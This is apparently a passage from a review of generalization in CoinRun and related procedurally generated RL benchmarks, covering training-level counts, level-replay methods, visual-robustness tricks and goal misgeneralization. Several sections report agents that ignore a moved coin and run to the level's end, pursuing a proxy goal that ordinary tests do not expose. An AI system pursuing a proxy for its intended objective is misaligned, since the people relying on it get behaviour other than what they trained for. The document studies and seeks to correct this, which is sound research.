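*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* includes a new experiment with 100 to 100,000 training levels in hard mode, using IMPALA-CNN, 200 million timesteps and four repeats. It shows the CoinRun scores only as a curve. OpenAI's public announcement, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), gives a rough threshold for all the games, including CoinRun, of 500 to 1,000 training levels before agents can generalize to new ones. Agents overfit strongly to small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores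 on training levels and new ones.

In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) trained agents on only 200 levels of the new CoinRun, and the agents still got the coin in about 86% of episodes on levels they hadn't seen. The threshold of 500 to 1,000 levels therefore shouldn't be read as a sharp boundary, although these agents played in easy mode and so faced an easier test.

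### Choosing which levels to train on

Two training sets of the same size may not be equally useful. Yang, Yang and Tang (2021), in *Active Reinforcement Learning over MDPs*, tried to find the most useful half of a set of 400 CoinRun levels. Their program trains the agent on a few levels, tests it on the unused levels, and adds the ones where it scores lowest to the training set. The program repeats this process until the training set has 200 levels.

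After 4 million timesteps, including testing, agents trained on 200 selected levels solved 61.6% of 600 new levels. Agents trained on all 400 levels solved 61.4% after 8 million timesteps. The difference was not statistically significant over 20 runs of each, so the selected half seems to have been about as useful as the whole set.

This doesn't show that selection helped, since 200 random levels might have done just as well. Yang and colleagues report that their selected levels were significantly better than random ones. But their reported average for random sets of 200, and the shortfall of the worst run, are identical to those for all 400 levels. One row is probably a copying mistake, which makes the comparison unreliable. The training runs were also very short, at most a thirtieth as long as those in the main CoinRun experiment. All 400 levels must still be made before the program can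 choose among them, so the method reduces the amount of practice but not the number of levels needed.

Jiang and colleagues did a cleaner comparison, in which every agent had the same 200 levels and only the choice of the next level differed. Their method scores each level by the average size of PPO's advantage estimates in the latest episode there, ignoring their signs. A high score means that the agent's predictions were far off, so it probably has something left to learn. If $r_i$ is the rank of level $i$ by this score and $u_i$ is the number of episodes since the agent last played it, the probability of playing it next is

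$$P_i = 0.9\,\frac{r_i^{-10}}{\sum_j r_j^{-10}} + 0.1\,\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

The second-ranked level has a thousandth of the top level's weight, so about 90% of choices go to whichever level currently ranks first. The top level's score changes after each visit, so other levels can take its place. The second term ensures that old scores are eventually updated.

In CoinRun, this method raised the average score on new levels from 8.6 to 8.8 out of 10, a gain that could be due to chance over ten runs. Garcin and colleagues later got the same small gain by favouring levels with poor value estimates. A rival method, which favours levels where the agent's score is changing fastest, reached 9.2. It cut the failure rate from about 14% to 8%, a difference of more than four standard errors. In the original game, doubling the training set from 500 to 1,000 levels raised the success rate of IMPALA-CNN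 agents by 4.6 percentage points. Choosing levels well can therefore help about as much as doubling their number, at least in CoinRun. In Starpilot, the rival method lowered the score from 26.8 to 19.8.

Jiang and colleagues also come closest here to testing the idea of a curriculum. In a difficult set of gridworld mazes, their method gradually shifted towards harder levels without any information about difficulty. Agents that trained this way on 6,000 levels did better on new levels than agents that trained on levels drawn at random from about 4 billion. The order of training levels can evidently matter more than their number, but this doesn't show that an implicit curriculum caused the rise in Platforms.

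### Level counts in more recent work

The most detailed later curve for CoinRun itself is in *Understanding RL Vision*, and it runs from 100 to 100,000 training levels. More recent CoinRun studies tend to fix the number of training levels. Keshari used 200, while Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, trained 3,000 agents on 20 levels each and tested them on 500 new ones. They could partly predict an agent's score on new levels from simple statistics of its weights, with a correlation of 0.57. So agents trained on the same number of levels can differ in ways that are detectable in their weights, though these agents trained for only 150,000 timesteps and had no convolutional layers.

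In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained PPO agents on up to 50,000 generated levels of Super Mario Bros., a game similar to CoinRun, and tested them on 1,000 others. All the agents earned rewards for progress and for winning. "Runners" earned only these, while "killers" also earned rewards for defeating enemies and "collectors" for picking up coins and other items.

| Level count in Mario | Runner, levels won (%) | Killer, levels won (%) | Collector, levels won (%) |
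|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

As in CoinRun, agents needed thousands of training levels to do well on new ones. But Arimura and colleagues counted a level as won if the agent succeeded in any of ten attempts, so their figures are not comparable with CoinRun success rates. For the runner trained on 50,000 levels, the success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 6.5% to 64.8%. They give no scores on training levels, so the gap between training and test performance cannot be calculated. They also kept only test levels with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies, which may have made the test harder than training.

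The CoinRun results show no decline like the killer's between 10,000 and 50,000 levels. Arimura and colleagues suggest that fighting enemies takes more practice to learn, and that the agent got too little practice on each level because the total training time was fixed. If so, adding levels without adding training time can eventually hurt performance.

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train each of four language models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 kinds of generated problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. Accuracy on 50 other kinds rose with each larger collection for all four models, which Zeng and colleagues compare to the Procgen results. Because they varied the number of kinds of problem, the closest equivalent would be training an agent on more games, not on more levels of CoinRun. Each generator can produce unlimited new problems,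 so memorizing a fixed set of them can't explain why models trained on a single kind did worse on the 50 test kinds.

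## Tests with moved coins and unfamiliar graphics

The CoinRun test levels were new to the agents but came from the same generator as the training levels, so the two sets share everything the generator keeps fixed. Cobbe and colleagues' generator always places the coin at the far right and picks its graphics from a limited stock of pictures. An agent can depend on both facts and still play unseen levels almost perfectly, however many levels the experimenters use. Researchers have to change the generator to find out what happens when such a fact no longer holds.

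### Running past the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents with the IMPALA network on 100,000 levels of Procgen's CoinRun for 200 million timesteps, with the coin always at the end of the level. They then tested the agents on new levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored it. They still got past the obstacles and sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the end.

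A later version of the paper calls this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a changed environment but uses them for something other than what the reward was for. The term means only that "get to the end of the level" predicts the agent's behaviour better than "get the coin", not that the network contains an explicit goal. Koch and colleagues counted these failures separately from those in which the character died or got stuck, because only dying or getting stuck shows a lack of skill.

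They also measured the network's value estimate across 950 pictures. It was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no measurable difference. In another test, they let the character pass through the end wall. The character reached the wall in 114 episodes and kept moving right through it every time, although the value estimate was highest just before the wall. Apparently, the policy had learned to go right, while the value estimate depended on the wall.

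The same researchers tried the network from *Understanding RL Vision* that had trained on endless new levels. It also ran past the coin, even though it had a feature for coins. That feature may respond to a coin only in its usual surroundings. The network once mistook a yellow-brown background shape for a coin when the shape appeared next to a wall.

### How often agents miss a moved coin

Koch and colleagues show their failure rates only in a graph. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same number of training levels and timesteps, and gave exact figures for 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels.

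A policy that ignores the picture and picks at random among three rightward moves got the coin in 55.50% of levels, so the trained agent's score is little evidence that it was usually going for the coin. A coin halfway along a level often lies in the character's path, and the character has to survive only half the obstacles to reach it. The trained agent beat the random policy by only 8% of the gap between 55.50% and 100%. Armstrong and colleagues think even this small lead may come from avoiding monsters and pits. In one of their examples, the coin is visible behind the character, which jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

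Not all of the remaining 41% of levels show goal misgeneralization, because in some the character died or got stuck. The scoring differs from Koch and colleagues', so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

### Why more ordinary levels could not correct this

On ordinary levels, running to the end earns the same reward as going for the coin, so no episode ever penalizes an agent for ignoring the coin. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels with a moved coin, and $m$ the amount by which a policy that always runs to the end falls short of an equally skilled coin-seeking policy on those levels. If the two do equally well on ordinary levels, the difference in their average success rates is

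$$J(\pi_{\text{coin}}) - J(\pi_{\text{end}}) = \alpha\, m$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is zero, however many levels there are. The generalization gap doesn't reveal the problem either, because ordinary test levels also have $\alpha = 0$.

The biases of the network and the algorithm then determine which of the two policies the agent learns. Koch and colleagues suggest that it learns to run to the end because the actions are simple, since the agent just keeps moving right.

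They also trained agents with the coin in a random place 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the time. As this share grew, the agents less often missed the coin and ran to the end. On one reading of their graph, 2% was enough to cut such failures to about a third. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent also learned to collect coins elsewhere in the level. Training therefore doesn't have to include every possible position, as long as the coin and the end of the level are no longer in the same place.

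Moving just 2% of the coins has a surprisingly large effect. If $m$ is no more than 0.41, the share of moved coins that Armstrong's agent failed to get, then ignoring the coin lowers average success by less than one percentage point. But if episodes are about as long as in the original experiment, 200 million timesteps contain well over a million of them. Tens of thousands of those would have a moved coin, which gives PPO many chances to learn that running past it earns no reward.

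### Finding the levels that matter

Experimenters can add levels with moved coins only if they already suspect that the coin's position is a problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a method that finds such levels without anyone having to specify the problem in advance. They prove that when such levels are rare enough, an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still score close to the best possible in training. The proof shows only that this can happen, because it doesn't model which policy training tends to find.

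Other experiments used three maze games instead of CoinRun. In one, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so going there nearly always works. When training levels were drawn at random, the agents kept going to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. This threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only 1% in a game with cheese on a dish. The 2% that helped in CoinRun therefore does not apply to all games.

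The alternative is to practise more on levels with high *regret*, which is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's own return:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, \ell) = \max_{\pi'} J_\ell(\pi') - J_\ell(\pi)$$

A mouse that always runs to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it is elsewhere. A program that favours high-regret levels will therefore replay the rare levels that expose the mistake. One of the methods is a version of Jiang and colleagues' prioritized level replay. Another also makes small edits to the levels it replays.

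In the corner game, every regret-based method worked with 1% of such levels, a tenth of what random selection needed. The editing method worked in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%, but only when the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level. In practice, a program has to estimate that return, for example from the highest return the agent has earned on the level. With that estimate, a level where the agent has never done well seems to offer nothing to learn. The editing method did worse than random selection in the game with keys and chests when it used this kind of estimate.

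The methods also can't replay levels that don't exist. When training included no levels of the right kind, the editing method succeeded only when its edits could create some. For CoinRun, someone would therefore have to include the coin's position among the things the program can change, though the program wouldn't need advance information that moving the coin matters.

### Correcting the agent after training

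Two other groups kept the training levels unchanged and tried to correct the agent after training. Armstrong and colleagues' method, ACE, lets the agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward. It compares what the agent sees there with what it saw in training and produces two guesses at what the reward was for. In CoinRun, one guess corresponded to the coin and the other to the right-hand end of the level.

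A person then picks the correct guess from two pictures, and the agent trains for another 100,000 timesteps with that guess as its reward. This raised its success rate from 59.13% to 71.70%. An agent that pursued both guesses at once, without the person's choice, reached 65.42%. Armstrong and colleagues call the increase to 71.70% a more than fourfold improvement, but they are comparing the agents' leads over blind running, which were 16.2 and 3.6 percentage points. The agent still failed to get the coin in 28% of levels, and ACE is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

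In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask for help when it was unsure. A second agent, trained with moved coins, then chose the action. This improved the score, but when the researchers measured uncertainty by the agent's action probabilities, most requests came at the far wall, after the character had passed the coin, and asking at random moments worked significantly better.

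To see why, the researchers used levels with moved coins to train separate programs to decide when to ask. A program that received the raw picture asked on 11.4% of timesteps with a coin in view and never when there was no coin in view. A program that received only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of timesteps with a coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin. That would explain why the agent's own uncertainty is such a poor warning, but the second program may simply have failed to use information about the coin that was there.

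It would also help to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn, but this evidently depends on the details of the game and the training. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always chose the star, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents on objects of various colours and shapes and found that shape usually mattered more.

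The preferences were at least consistent. Brown and Young fitted a score to each object for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs held out from the fitting, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. They also found that preferences from a first stage of training often survived a second stage with a different goal. If CoinRun agents are similar, moving the coin only late in training might not completely undo the habit of running right.

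### New graphics on a familiar level

Lee and colleagues changed the appearance of CoinRun instead. The game has 34 backgrounds, six kinds of ground, five characters and nine moving obstacles, so even an unlimited number of ordinary levels would show no other images.

In their smaller experiment, they trained agents on a single level for 100 million timesteps and then changed only the background. A recording of the button presses from a successful episode should still have reached the coin, since the background has no effect on the game. The agents responded to the picture, however, and most of them failed. The regularizers had the settings that Cobbe and colleagues had found best, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs:

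| Method | Success with the training background (%) | Success with new backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 100 | 34.6 ± 4.5 |
| Dropout | 100 | 25.3 ± 12.0 |
| L2 penalty | 98.3 | 34.1 ± 5.4 |
| Batch normalization | 93.3 | 31.5 ± 13.1 |
| Cutout | 100 | 41.9 ± 5.5 |
| Random changes of colour and contrast | 100 | 43.1 ± 1.4 |
| Random layer | 95.0 | 76.7 ± 1.3 |
| Random layer with matching penalty | 100 | 78.1 ± 3.5 |

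The results of the first four methods are too close together, given their spread, to rank. The random layer is clearly better than all the others. It is a convolutional layer between the picture $s$ and the agent's network, and its weights $\phi$ are never trained. The program draws new weights at random for each round of training, so the agent receives a distorted picture $f(s; \phi)$ with different colours and textures each time. The program leaves the picture unchanged in 10% of cases, because training only on distorted pictures is harder.

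The layer applies the same small filters everywhere, so a pit stays where it was and keeps roughly the same outline. An agent that recognizes the pit by its colour will often fail in training, while an agent that relies on its outline will not. The matching penalty pushes in the same direction. If $h$ stands for the values in the last hidden layer, the program adds

$$0.002\,\big\lVert h(f(s;\phi)) - h(s) \big\rVert^2$$

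to the quantity that training minimizes, so that the network responds similarly to the clean and the distorted picture. During the test, the program distorts each picture in ten different ways and averages the resulting action probabilities.

Lee and colleagues also ran a larger experiment with 500 training levels, which produced the 58.7% and 39.8% success rates mentioned earlier. The training levels used half of the available graphics, and the 1,000 test levels used the other half. The test levels also had new layouts, so an agent could fail because of unfamiliar graphics or an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles. The single-level experiment is therefore a better measure of the effect of graphics alone, even though its training was much narrower.

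The random layer can also remove a misleading clue from images. Lee and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. Brightness matched species in every training picture, just as the coin is always at the end of the level in CoinRun. The ordinary classifier was right 40.3% of the time, worse than guessing, and adding the random layer raised this to 84.4%.

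A method can therefore stop a model from relying on the wrong clue by destroying that clue, even if no training examples separate it from the right one. The random layer destroys brightness and colour but leaves the coin at the far right, so it gives a CoinRun agent no new reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level.

### What each kind of test can measure

These results don't necessarily count against the original experiment, because Cobbe and colleagues never presented the generalization gap as a measure of how agents perform under other rules. It may also seem unfair to expect an agent to work out that the coin mattered when the coin was always at the end of the level. Koch and colleagues accept that the training levels don't show which of the two mattered, but they argue that this is the problem, because complex real tasks are likely to contain similar coincidences.

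The gap between training and test performance is a good way to detect memorization as long as both sets of levels come from the same distribution. A test with moved coins would be a poor way to detect it, since an agent can fail that test without having memorized any levels. But a small gap is not evidence that the agent is going for the coin, so people who want to use the agent in a changed game need to test that separately.

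Such a test is harder to interpret because the change may also make the game easier or harder. The blind policy in the work of Armstrong and colleagues is one way to deal with this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) instead uses more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. Most of them simplify the game, so a human player should do at least as well as before. If an agent's score falls on an easier version, difficulty can't be the reason, and the agent was probably relying on something that the change removed.

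Each of these tests covers only the change its designers thought of, so an agent that collects moved coins may still fail against a new background. It also makes sense to run the ordinary test on unseen levels first, because an agent that dies at the first pit doesn't get far enough to show whether it would have stopped for the coin.
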